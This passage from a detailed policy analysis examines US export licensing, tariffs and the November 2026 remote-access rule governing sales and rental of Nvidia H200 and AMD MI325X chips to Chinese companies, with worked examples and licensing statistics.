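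BIS does not explain the difference. In the second row, it probably wants to control the route, since a shipment from Taipei would bypass the American laboratory and American customs. That can't be the reason for the third row, because chips for Malaysia could also leave from California. There, BIS may be concerned about Chinese companies building up computing power abroad, and the remote-access rule of November 2026 suggests the same concern.

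The January rule offers little direct business to distributors in third countries. Only a person in the United States can apply for a licence to export from there, and the certifications on American sales and foundry capacity require figures that normally only the chip's designer has. A Singapore dealer with 1,000 H200s in its warehouse and a customer in Shanghai could in theory send the chips to California for testing and find an applicant there. It would still need Nvidia's help with the paperwork and would have to pay the duty. To send the chips straight to Shanghai, the dealer would have to apply for a licence under a presumption of denial.

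A Chinese tenant of a Malaysian data centre may hope to install its own H200s there. Even if the tenant has a licence for the same model in China, the data-centre operator cannot assume that BIS would approve the Malaysian site.

### What BIS and its critics say

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the rule is necessary to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. It says the conditions will give it more information about what companies export. They are also meant to keep China's computing capability from exceeding that of the United States and to protect American access to foundry capacity. BIS does not estimate how much the licensed chips would add to China's computing power, so a reader cannot tell how close the caps would let China come to matching the United States. Each qualifying chip model has its own cap, and the rule sets no overall ceiling.

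Legislators from both parties objected as soon as President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales, which they argue harm the United States. Criticism of the licensing process was sharpest after Congress saw who the buyers were. In *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, former US official Chris McGuire questioned whether the Commerce Department had carried out any serious national security review. The department answered that applicants must meet significant extra security requirements to qualify for case-by-case review.

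Both statements can be true. The certifications are demanding on paper, but they are mostly promises, and only the details of individual decisions would show how thoroughly officials checked them.

### The licensing records

Licence details are normally confidential. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under the Export Control Reform Act to publish some of them. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls the release the most detailed disclosure in the law's history.

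Records released by a House committee include a BIS summary dated 11 May 2026, which covers H200s and MI325Xs from December 2025 onwards. According to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), companies applied to sell 3,444,160 chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868 of them (26%) across 21 applications. The committee named four of the buyers.

| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of approvals |
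|---|---|---|
| Tencent and its subsidiaries | 150,000 | 17.0% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 8.5% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 4.9% |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| All others | 607,868 | 69.1% |

If all the approved chips were H200s, they would have a combined TPP of about 13.9 billion. That is more than seventeen times what the abandoned Diffusion Rule would have let a middle-tier country such as Malaysia import over three years, not counting any bonus for security assurances. To ship them all within the 50% cap, Nvidia and AMD would have to sell at least 1.76 million of the two models in the United States. Neither company publishes unit sales by model, so outsiders cannot check whether they have reached that number.

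BIS cut some requests heavily. On 19 December 2025 Nvidia applied to export 445,000 H200s to Tencent, nearly three times what BIS had approved for the company by May. The business magazine Caixin, in *美国接受中企340万颗芯片出口申请 仅批87.9万大量未出货* (2026), reports 948,950 chips for Alibaba and its subsidiaries. That must be the number requested, since it exceeds the total BIS approved for all companies. But Caixin's figures for Tencent, Baidu and BYD match the approvals, so its list cannot be used to compare the four companies.

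BIS may not have refused all of the other 2.56 million chips. It can also return an application without deciding it, typically because the application is incomplete or the applicant has withdrawn it, and some applications may still have been pending in May. The 3.4 million chips requested may also exceed actual demand, because companies that expect their requests to be cut have reason to ask for more than they need, and two suppliers may apply to serve the same customer.

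All four named buyers are on the Pentagon's list of companies that it alleges have links to the Chinese military. McGuire called it "astonishing" that over 30% of the chips sent to China had gone to such companies. That share is correct for approvals (272,000 chips, or 31%), but the records do not show how many chips arrived. Some of the recipients joined the list only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), which cites Bloomberg Law.

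The Pentagon's list is also separate from the Entity List and from the EAR's definition of a military end user. A company on the Pentagon's list is not automatically ruled out for a chip licence, but its listing gives officials a reason to examine the application more closely.

The committee was more troubled by some of the intermediaries in Nvidia's applications, calling them possible fronts for smuggling. According to J News Network, the committee's summary names Maginfra of Beijing, New Matrix Information Technologies and Aivres Systems, and cites public reports that raised questions about diversion. The allegation is based on press coverage, but any foreign distributor or server maker that agrees to appear in a licence application now risks being named publicly by Congress.

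EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) points out that the approved entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". This is consistent with Reuters' report in May that BIS had cleared about ten companies to buy H200s and none had received any. But the label gives the status when BIS compiled the records, and companies have shipped chips since. The records are good evidence of what BIS was willing to permit in those months, but Nvidia's accounts and reporting on the Chinese side are better sources for what reached China.

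### What Beijing has told its companies

China has discouraged purchases of American AI chips mainly through meetings, instructions to companies and decisions on individual imports. Foreign sellers therefore have no published regulation to consult and must rely largely on press reports and their customers.

The pattern began with the H20 in July 2025. Two weeks after Nvidia said the US government would let it resume sales of the chip, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company to explain the chip's alleged security risks. Nvidia denied that its chips contain back doors. Bloomberg reported in August that Chinese officials had urged the country's companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work.

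Nvidia's H20 sales almost vanished. Fortune (2025) reported that a few Chinese customers had received American licences but that Nvidia had booked no H20 revenue from China in the quarter to July. VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call puts H20 sales in the following quarter at about $50 million and attributes the missing orders to geopolitics and stronger competition in China. Nvidia's total revenue that quarter was $57 billion.

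The H200 is much more powerful, and Chinese companies wanted it more, but Beijing was again reluctant. In January 2026, within days of the American rule, Reuters reported that customs officials had told their agents that H200s were not permitted to enter the country, and that the government had told technology companies to buy them only when necessary.

Later in the year the government made exceptions. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS at the Commerce Department, told Congress that shipments had started but there had been "very few". In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. These deliveries needed Chinese import licences as well as American export licences. According to James, the US allowed each company to buy up to 100,000 chips, but Beijing required them to keep most of that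 allowance outside the mainland.

That last condition is hard to meet under the American rule. A Chinese company seeking chips for use in Malaysia or Singapore would face the presumption of denial. Hong Kong and Macau are the only places outside the mainland that meet both governments' conditions, because the EAR treats Hong Kong as part of China and the January rule covers Macau by name. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), another Reuters report, describes a stockpile of around 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to approve large-scale imports. The two governments' conditions may help explain why the chips are there.

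### How many chips arrived

According to the same report, several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. Nvidia's accounts allow a rough check. Its August forecast for the next quarter assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China, but in the three months to 25 October it sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and systems of the H200's generation there. Assuming an H200 costs between $25,000 and $30,000, that would pay for 80,000 to 96,000 of them. The true number may be lower, because the total can include complete systems.

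About eight or nine companies with 10,000 chips each would account for that revenue, so the two sources are broadly consistent. Together they suggest Chinese customers had bought somewhat under 100,000 H200s by late October, around a tenth of what BIS had approved by May. The estimate leaves out AMD, which has not said how many MI325Xs it delivered.

The Hong Kong stockpile is harder to reconcile with these figures. At the same prices, 600,000 H200s would be worth $15 billion to $18 billion, several times what Nvidia reported as sales to China. Either Nvidia has not yet booked most of those chips as sold to Chinese customers, or Reuters' sources overstated the number, but no public document shows which.

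On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. It came less than a week after Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, resigned as chief executive. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) describes the new management as noticeably more cautious about China. Harvey Jones, the new chair, said national security was changing Nvidia's market, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

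Nvidia can afford the caution. The $2.4 billion was about 2% of the $115.8 billion that Nvidia took in that quarter.

Nvidia itself decided on the halt, and the January rule and the licences remain in place. BIS licences normally last four years, so Nvidia could resume deliveries under those it holds unless BIS revokes them. Traders may offer H200s from Hong Kong to buyers elsewhere. Such a sale would be a reexport from China, subject to the conditions of the original licence, and the seller would need a new licence to supply a buyer in Jakarta or Bangkok.

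## Tariffs on AI chips

Since 15 January 2026, the United States has charged a 25% tariff on H200 chips that arrive from Taiwan on their way to China. A tariff is a tax on imports, so it would not normally affect American companies' sales to China. It affects these chips because, under a condition BIS introduced the same day, they qualify for case-by-case review only if they pass through the United States for testing. The tariff became the way to collect the 25% of H200 sales to China that President Trump had said in December 2025 would go to the United States.

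### What the duty covers

Trump imposed the duty under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. He cited dependence on foreign factories as the threat, since the United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs. *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026) contains his proclamation and the technical annex.

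The duty applies to chips in two bands. The lower band covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second. The upper band covers chips with a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 and bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes a second. The H200 falls in the lower band and AMD's MI325X in the upper one, and Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Proclamation invoking Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act* lists both as covered. The duty does not apply to the B200, whose TPP is too high for either band, or to the older H100, whose memory bandwidth is too low. A future chip with a TPP of 19,000 and a bandwidth of 5,500 gigabytes a second could qualify for case-by-case review without being subject to the duty, unless the president changed the bands.

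The duty also applies to boards and servers that contain a covered chip, if they fall under one of three tariff codes for computer units and parts. The importer then pays 25% on the whole board or server, including its ordinary processors, memory and power supplies.

Seven uses are exempt: data centres, repairs and replacements, research and development, startups, consumer electronics, civil industry and the public sector. All seven must be in the United States, and the commerce secretary can add others that strengthen the American supply chain. A data centre qualifies only if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. The definition of a startup comes from securities law and can include a company with annual revenue of more than $1 billion.

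*President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, by the law firm White & Case, describes the duty as applying to products "not intended for use in the United States". This is nearly right, but an established company equipping a 40-megawatt data centre in Ohio would also have to pay the duty unless another exemption applied.

US customs normally refunds 99% of the duty on imports that are re-exported unused, under a procedure called drawback. The proclamation bars drawback for the chip duty.

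The rules for foreign trade zones are less clear. These are sites in the United States where companies can hold foreign goods without paying duty until the goods enter the American market. Covered chips must enter a zone in "privileged foreign status", which fixes their tariff treatment on arrival. But the duty applies only to goods "entered for consumption", meaning released into the domestic market. Read literally, this would let an exporter test H200s inside a zone and send them to China without paying the duty. That would defeat the duty's apparent purpose, and BIS could prevent it with a licence condition. An exporter should get a customs ruling before setting a price that assumes no duty is owed.

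### One shipment from Taiwan to Shenzhen

Suppose Nvidia has a licence to sell 1,000 H200 modules to a company in Shenzhen. Assume that each module costs $27,500, the middle of the range used above to estimate Nvidia's China sales, and that no other duties apply.

The modules fly from Taipei to Los Angeles. None of the exemptions applies, because the buyer will use the chips in China. If customs values the modules at the Chinese buyer's price, the shipment is worth $27.5 million and Nvidia owes $6.875 million. A laboratory tests a sample, the modules continue to Shenzhen, and Nvidia gets no refund of the duty. To recover the full duty from the buyer, Nvidia would have to charge about $36,667 per module, because it would owe a quarter of that higher price in duty and keep the original $27,500.

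The true cost may be much lower. Customs usually values goods at the price paid in the sale that brought them to the United States, which here could be what Nvidia pays its manufacturers in Taiwan. If that were $10,000 per module, another assumed figure, the duty would be $2,500, or about 9% of the Chinese buyer's price. The 25% duty would bring in less than the earlier 15% revenue share whenever the import value was below 60% of the selling price.

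Nvidia does not publish the values it declares to customs. If they matched its selling prices, the $2.4 billion of licensed products it sold to China in the quarter to October would have produced at most $600 million in duty. Nvidia stopped those shipments in November, so the duty has presumably raised little from its trade with China since then.

### The revenue share and the ban on taxing exports

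In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from licensed chip sales in China. Trump told reporters he had first asked Nvidia for 20%. When Nvidia reported its results later that month, the government had still not published a regulation to collect the money, and the company warned investors that the arrangement could lead to lawsuits. Nvidia sold roughly $50 million of H20s in the following quarter, and 15% of that would have been only $7.5 million.

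The main legal objection was based on the US Constitution, which provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." In 1998 the Supreme Court held that exporters did not have to pay a harbour charge based on the value of their cargo. The charge was a tax because it did not reflect the services they used. A charge set as a percentage of revenue is open to the same objection. The Export Control Reform Act also forbids the government from charging a fee to consider a licence application.

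Defenders of the arrangement could argue that the constitutional ban on export taxes did not cover H20s shipped straight from Taiwan to China, because those chips had never been "exported from any State". They could also say that the companies had agreed to the arrangement, but this was a weaker defence because the companies had little choice if they wanted licences.

The 25% duty avoids much of this. The Constitution lets Congress tax imports, and Congress gave the president power over imports in Section 232. Customs collects the duty before any export takes place, and importers have no constitutional right to a refund when they re-export goods. The Supreme Court struck down many of Trump's other tariffs in February 2026, but that case concerned a different law.

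The tariff could still be challenged as a tax on exports, which the Constitution bans. In *Turpin v. Burgess* (1886), the Supreme Court read the ban as covering taxes imposed on goods because their owner intends to export them. An H200 for a large data centre in Texas enters tariff-free and an identical one for Shenzhen does not, so a challenger could argue that the intended export triggers the tax. The new route also removes the best defence of the revenue share, which was that the chips did not leave from an American state. The government could answer that some domestic users also pay the tariff, such as the data centre in Ohio.

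A challenger could also question the national-security finding, since chips that pass through the United States on their way to China do little to make the country more dependent on foreign factories. The duty is much easier to defend than the revenue share, but a court that looked at the duty's practical effect might still treat it as a tax on exports. Nvidia and AMD would be the obvious plaintiffs, but they have good reason not to antagonise the government that issues their export licences.

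### What buyers and manufacturers elsewhere pay

A Malaysian data centre that buys H200s directly from Taiwan pays no American duty, because the chips never enter the United States. But if the Miami distributor in the earlier São Paulo example imported the university's eight H200 servers from Taiwan this year, it paid the duty and cannot reclaim it. At an assumed import value of $300,000 per server, the duty on all eight is $600,000. Shipping the servers directly from Taipei would avoid the duty but would still require a BIS licence. An American factory that builds H200 servers for European customers also pays a duty it cannot reclaim on the modules it imports, unless the commerce secretary exempts that use.

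Governments and manufacturers in third countries have more at stake in US tariffs on their exports. Some of these tariffs are in force and others are proposed.

| Measure | Rate | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Section 232 duty on H200-class chips | 25% | in force since 15 January 2026 |
| Exemption for large US data centres | no duty | in force, under review |
| Broader Section 232 chip tariff | not announced | promised |
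| Section 301 duties over forced labour | 10% to 12.5% | in force since 24 July 2026 |
| Section 301 duties over excess capacity | caps of 10% to 20% | proposed on 25 November 2026 |

*Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) credits the data-centre exemption with letting $143.2 billion of computer processing units into the United States almost untaxed in the first half of the year. This overstates the exemption's current effect, because products outside the two bands, such as B200 servers, would owe no tariff even without it. The figure better indicates how much trade would be exposed if Washington ended the exemption and also extended the tariff to servers in general.

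The commerce secretary had until 1 July to update President Trump on the market for data-centre chips, so that he could decide whether to change the duty. Stan's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (2026) pointed out in late August that the update had not appeared. The proclamation did not require anyone to publish it, so the secretary may have delivered it privately. The exemption was still under review in October, according to the CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026).

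CCIA, an American technology industry association that lobbies to keep and widen the exemption, estimates that a 25% tariff on chips and servers would work like a 15.6% tax on building data centres, which implies that chips and servers make up about 62% of the cost. It expects the United States to lose about $180 billion a year in investment and output, twice its June estimate, mainly because planned construction has grown. CCIA has an interest in the result, and tariff relief for companies that build in the United States would reduce the loss. Some loss is still plausible, and some of the lost American projects could go to other countries, where the tariff would not apply to servers.

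### The broader chip tariff and the terms for Taiwan and South Korea

The January proclamation also outlined a second phase, a tariff on semiconductors in general at a "significant" rate, with relief for companies that invest in American production. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick returned to this plan on 2 September. The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026) reports him saying that companies producing in the United States would pay no duty and that others should expect tariffs. Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* reports a looser condition, that a commitment to manufacture in the United States would be enough to avoid the duty. A company that has announced an American factory but not opened it could owe the full tariff under the first condition and nothing under the second.

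The tariff could extend to data-centre servers, laptops and games consoles, according to the Free Press Journal's *Trump Plans Chip Tariffs That Could Hit Servers & Laptops*. Trump has not yet imposed it.

Taiwan negotiated its relief in advance. Under terms the Commerce Department published in January 2026, a Taiwanese company building chip factories in the United States may import 2.5 times their planned capacity free of Section 232 duty during construction. Once a factory is complete, the allowance falls to 1.5 times its capacity. A company building a plant for 20,000 wafers a month could import the equivalent of 50,000 a month duty-free, then 30,000 after the plant opened. In return, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion, and Taiwan's government promised to guarantee the same amount in credit.

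In June, Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun was still negotiating the duty-free quota and a list of exemptions, according to *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026), from the Taiwanese news agency 中央社. If Washington imposed the broader tariff before these were settled, she hoped it would do so as late as possible.

South Korea, home of the memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix, has a less specific assurance. In November 2025 Washington said it intended to give Korea chip tariff terms no less favourable than those in any later agreement covering at least as much chip trade, which in practice means Taiwan's agreement. Neither country's arrangement reduces the current duty on H200s bound for China, because the annex applies that duty to products "of all countries".

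This approach rewards companies for moving production to America, and TSMC is doing so on a large scale. The White House announced in *President Trump Delivers Historic Investment in American Technological Dominance* (2026) that Trump joined business leaders in early December to break ground on an expansion of TSMC's Arizona site. A smaller chipmaker that cannot afford an American factory would have to pay the tariff or give up sales in the United States.

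### The Section 301 duties

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the United States retaliate against foreign practices that it considers unfair to American commerce. The United States has used it twice this year in ways that affect electronics manufacturers. In July, duties of 10% to 12.5% took effect against 60 economies that, in its view, do too little to keep out goods made with forced labour (Hsiao, *Japan, Korea, and Taiwan face fresh 10-12.5% US tariffs*, 2026). Taiwan's rate is 10% on certain products, but *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) reported that the final rate would depend on a separate investigation into excess manufacturing capacity.

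That investigation ended on 25 November, when the Office of the United States Trade Representative found against 14 economies (USTR, 2026). *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (Reuters, in The Korea Times, 2026) gives the proposed caps.

| Economies | Proposed cap |
|---|---|
| Singapore | 10% |
| Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the EU, Switzerland | 15% |
| India | 17% |
| Cambodia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Bangladesh | 18% |
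| Vietnam, China | 20% |

The caps depend on trade agreements, some of them unfinished. India's rate would rise to 25% and Vietnam's to 35% if their talks failed, and China's to 40% if its trade truce with Washington collapsed. South Korea could also face a 25% rate if it did not keep its commitments, according to *Korea challenges US claims of state-led manufacturing overcapacity* (Lee, 2026). Mexico, which sells many servers to the United States, is not on the list because its investigation is still open.

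The new duties would not be added in full to the forced-labour ones. Korean goods already face a 12.5% duty, and The Korea Times' *US proposes excess capacity tariffs on Korean goods within agreed 15% ceiling* (2026) explains that the proposal would add at most 2.5 percentage points. According to IndustryWeek's *US Unveils Proposed Tariffs on Major Partners, Including EU and China* (2026), only the higher of the two rates would apply, but the total is again 15%.

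For AI hardware, the list of exempt products matters more than the headline rate. *301草案細節曝光 AI伺服器擬豁免* (羅, 2026) reports that Taiwan's draft list exempts servers, processors, memory chips and network equipment, as well as goods already covered by Section 232 duties. But power supplies, batteries, fans and heat exchangers are exempt only if they are for civil aircraft. A Taiwanese company could therefore ship a complete AI server without the new duty, while a supplier sending $1 million of power supplies to a server factory in Texas would face up to $150,000 at the 15% cap, or $250,000 at the 25% fallback rate.

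Gundermann (2026) argues in *USTR's Overcapacity Findings* that the tariffs would hurt American efforts to reduce global excess capacity. CCIA objects that a remedy for surplus production makes little sense for computing equipment, which is in short supply. The draft exemptions partly address this objection by covering servers and chips, but they do not cover the power and cooling equipment that data centres also need. Until 5 January 2027, suppliers can submit written comments asking USTR to exempt more products. Hearings begin on 25 January.

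## Renting out computing power from data centres outside the United States

A company can use AI chips without owning them by renting servers in someone else's data centre and using them over the internet. Until 19 November 2026, a data centre outside the United States could rent American chips to Chinese companies in almost any quantity without a licence from BIS. It now needs one once the rented chips exceed a fixed amount of computing power, which 758 of Nvidia's H200s reach.

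### Why renting was lawful

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* discusses BIS opinions from 2009 and 2014, under which a company selling computing capacity was not exporting anything. The chips stay where they are, and the customer gets only the results of its own calculations.

In May 2025 BIS warned chip suppliers that they might need a licence if they knew a foreign cloud company would train models for Chinese military intelligence or for weapons of mass destruction. The headquarters rule also applied if the cloud company had a Chinese parent. Neither restriction covered a cloud company without a Chinese parent that served an ordinary commercial customer in China.

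The Wall Street Journal described one such arrangement in November 2025. Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for a data centre in Jakarta, and INF Tech, a Shanghai AI company, was going to use them. The newspaper presented the deal as lawful. If each chip had the TPP of a B200, their combined TPP was about 83 million, almost seven times the amount that now requires a licence.

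### The Megaspeed case

Outsiders find it hard to tell whether a data centre is renting out its chips or passing them on. Much of Washington's suspicion has centred on Megaspeed, which Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) describes as a Singapore-based data-centre business with Nvidia among its suppliers. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had split off from a Chinese games company and bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's products. It also said the Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese companies get around the export controls, and Singapore's police were looking into possible breaches of local law. Megaspeed said it complied with the law, and Nvidia said it had found no sign that anyone had diverted the chips.

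Those reports show that there were investigations, but not that Megaspeed broke any rule. Later coverage calls for the same caution. Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes Bloomberg as writing that the November rule followed an "alleged espionage scandal" involving Nvidia. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help the department answer its critics. The Information has also alleged, in connection with the scandal, that Nvidia sold more than $7 billion of chips to China.

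"Sales to China" could mean several things in a case like this. If someone moved servers from Malaysia to Shenzhen without a licence, that was a violation. So was a sale to a data-centre company with a concealed Chinese parent, even if the servers never left Malaysia. But if an independent company kept the servers and rented them to Chinese customers, it probably needed no licence before November 2026. Whether the allegations describe a crime therefore depends on who owned the operator and where the chips are now.

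### What the new control covers

BIS did not withdraw its old opinions, and renting out a server is still not an export. Instead, the new § 744.24 of the EAR requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer the chips in some cases. A supplier needs one if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data centre that gives a company headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country access to a significant volume of computing power.

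The Bureau of Industry and Security's new control covers foreign data centres "wherever located", including those in Johor, Mumbai or Frankfurt. Some early press reports got this wrong. The summary of *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the rule as restricting sales to data centres "in arms-embargoed nations", but chips going to those countries already needed a licence.

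It does not seem to cover data centres in the United States. Moving a chip from a warehouse in Texas to a data centre in Virginia is not an export or a reexport, nor is it an in-country transfer, since that term covers only transfers within a foreign country. So a Chinese company can apparently still rent many chips there under the 2009 opinion. The gap looks odd, although American authorities can investigate a data centre in Virginia much more easily than one in Johor.

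Whether the control applies depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its head office, not on the user's location. A Berlin team employed by a Hangzhou company triggers the control, but a Shanghai engineer employed by a German carmaker does not. Access can also be indirect, so if a Singapore reseller rents 1,000 H200s and sublets them to a Beijing startup, the data centre is serving a Chinese company. The words "to or for" a Chinese company probably also cover a Singapore contractor that trains a model on a Beijing company's behalf.

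Whether a supplier breaks the rule depends on what it knows at the time of the transaction. A Taiwanese server maker that ships to a data centre in India in December does not break the rule just because the data centre signs up a Chinese customer the following June. But the server maker can't ignore a press release that announced such a customer before the shipment.

Whether a supplier needs a licence to deliver chips also depends on the data centre's other customers. Suppose an operator in Mumbai has 5,000 H200s, rents 1,000 to a company from Shenzhen and orders 500 more for a Japanese bank. India is not one of the five countries where such orders now generally need a licence, but the supplier still needs one because the new chips are going to a data centre that provides significant computing power to a Chinese company.

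According to Morrison Foerster, the control covers chips in 3A090, computers in 4A090, related products with a ".z" code, and the associated software and technology. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory sold separately, which falls under 3A090.c.

The *de minimis* rule, the usual exemption for small amounts of American content, is not available either. Under that rule, a foreign-made product is normally outside the EAR if controlled American parts make up no more than 25% of its value, or 10% for a few destinations. Suppose a European company sells a prefabricated data hall for $10 million, with $2 million of US-origin chips inside. The chips are 20% of the value, so the company might otherwise have treated the hall as a European product. Under § 744.24, it has to consider the chips themselves, even when they are built into a larger system.

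### The threshold

Access becomes "significant" when it exceeds 12 million TPP in total. The number of chips this allows depends on the model.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,918 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |

For the B200, that is 42 of Nvidia's eight-chip servers, which draw about 600 kilowatts before cooling, a small fraction of what a large data centre uses. The Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer in a middle-tier country import more than twice that much computing power every year without a licence.

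The threshold also applies to the combined computing power of "linked data centres", meaning sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one unit. Suppose an operator rents a Chinese customer 500 H200s in Johor and another 500 in Jakarta. Each site provides about 7.9 million TPP, below the threshold. If the sites are linked, their total of about 15.8 million counts instead, and that is above the threshold. Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power for D:5 customers from the rest.

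It is less clear whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all of them combined. In explaining the control, BIS writes "an entity" in one sentence and "companies" in another. A cautious operator would count the chips rented by all its Chinese customers together. Two unrelated companies with 400 H200s each would then exceed the threshold, although neither does so alone.

Morrison Foerster expect the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be key issues in the public comments. Both sides have reasonable objections. A Chinese company with 757 H200s, the most it can rent from one site without a licence, could not build a frontier model. At 40% of their peak speed, the chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the amount at which the Diffusion Rule would have begun to control model weights. BIS could therefore raise the limit considerably without letting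 anyone train a model on that scale in a useful time.

Supporters of a low limit can point to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model with about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. H800s calculate as fast as H200s, so the same work would take roughly five months on 757 H200s. DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier experiments, which also need chips, but V3 was a very good model for its time. A company could also rent 750 H200s from each of ten unconnected operators and have nearly 119 million TPP without exceeding the threshold at any of them. It would be hard to train one large model on chips scattered like that, but fairly easy to run a finished one, because each site can answer its own users' requests.

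Another weakness is that TPP measures speed, not the amount of work done. A customer that uses 700 H200s all month gets 504,000 chip-hours, while one that uses 3,000 for two days gets 144,000. If BIS counts the capacity available at any one moment, as the threshold seems to require, only the operator serving the second customer needs a licence.

### When a data centre's use changes

A check at delivery would not be enough, because chips last for years and a data centre's customers change. BIS can regulate data centres that already have their chips because a change in end use counts as an in-country transfer, even if the chips stay in the same rack. If an operator starts providing more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get a licence, even if they took no part in the original purchase.

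An operator might cross the threshold without signing a new contract. For example, if a Singapore games company that rents 1,000 H200s sold itself to a group in Shenzhen, the data centre would be serving a customer with a Chinese parent. Rental contracts therefore need to require customers to announce a change of ownership in advance, and to let the operator suspend the service if they don't.

Operators of services that were already above the threshold before the rule came out have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Inquisitr wrongly reported that the whole rule takes effect after 90 days. An operator that took on a large Chinese customer in December would already need a licence.

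The operator has to obtain the licence by the February deadline, not just apply for it. Under Executive Order 12981, the agencies generally have 90 days to decide an application or pass it to the president, and that period can be paused while they wait for more information. An operator that applied on 5 December would have 74 days before the deadline. The comment period closes on 19 January, only 29 days before the deadline, so an operator cannot count on an amendment arriving in time.

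Operators that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions". This penalty is strange because BIS would normally call operating without a required licence a violation. The reason is probably that an operator who keeps running an existing service on chips it already has isn't doing anything that counts as an export, reexport or transfer. BIS may therefore have preferred to threaten the operator's future supplies, and elsewhere in the rule it mentions Entity List designations and temporary export bans for foreign companies that help evade the controls. An operator might have a reasonable legal argument that it needs no licence to continue, but it would risk losing access to Nvidia's chips by making that argument.

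### Data centres that served Chinese customers before November

Companies that rented computing power to Chinese customers in the past also have to consider what the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now says about those deals. Morrison Foerster regards some of its statements as contestable, and the dispute may depend on small differences in wording. BIS guidance from May 2026 described the headquarters rule as requiring a licence for exports "to" Chinese-headquartered companies, but in November BIS described the existing requirement as covering chips "for" them. A Malaysian operator that bought 1,500 chips to fill one Chinese company's order received them itself, so the seller needed no licence under the May wording. Under the November wording, BIS could argue that the chips were "for" the Chinese company all along.

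That argument would be difficult to reconcile with the 2009 and 2014 opinions, on which the whole industry relied. BIS also calls the restrictions in § 744.24 "new", and it would hardly have needed them if the headquarters rule already covered the same business. The concession BIS made to bona fide operators in May is weaker evidence against the argument. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), it covers only operators whose activities are otherwise consistent with the EAR, and whether they are consistent is the point in dispute.

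The maximum civil penalty under the Export Control Reform Act is a fixed amount of several hundred thousand dollars or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For 1,500 H200s at $27,500 each, that would be $82.5 million. BIS rarely imposes the maximum and would probably pursue the seller first, but an operator should know about this risk before it describes its past business in a licence application.

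An authoritative reading of the text may also be hard to get from BIS, which did not draft it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

### The exception for recommender systems

BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products an online shop displays or which videos a social media app plays next. It says these do not pose the same threat to national security. This exemption could be valuable to Chinese internet companies with many users abroad, because recommending videos to hundreds of millions of people takes a lot of computing power.

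It is hard for an operator to prove what its chips are doing. The same H200s can rank videos or train a language model, and an operator that rents out whole servers usually cannot see which program is running. It can ask the customer for a written description of the work and a promise not to change it. It can also watch for patterns of use that don't fit the stated work, since training a large language model tends to keep hundreds of chips busy at a steady rate for weeks, while traffic on a video app varies with the time of day. Neither method is conclusive, but if the customer refuses both, the operator would be unwise to rely on the exception.

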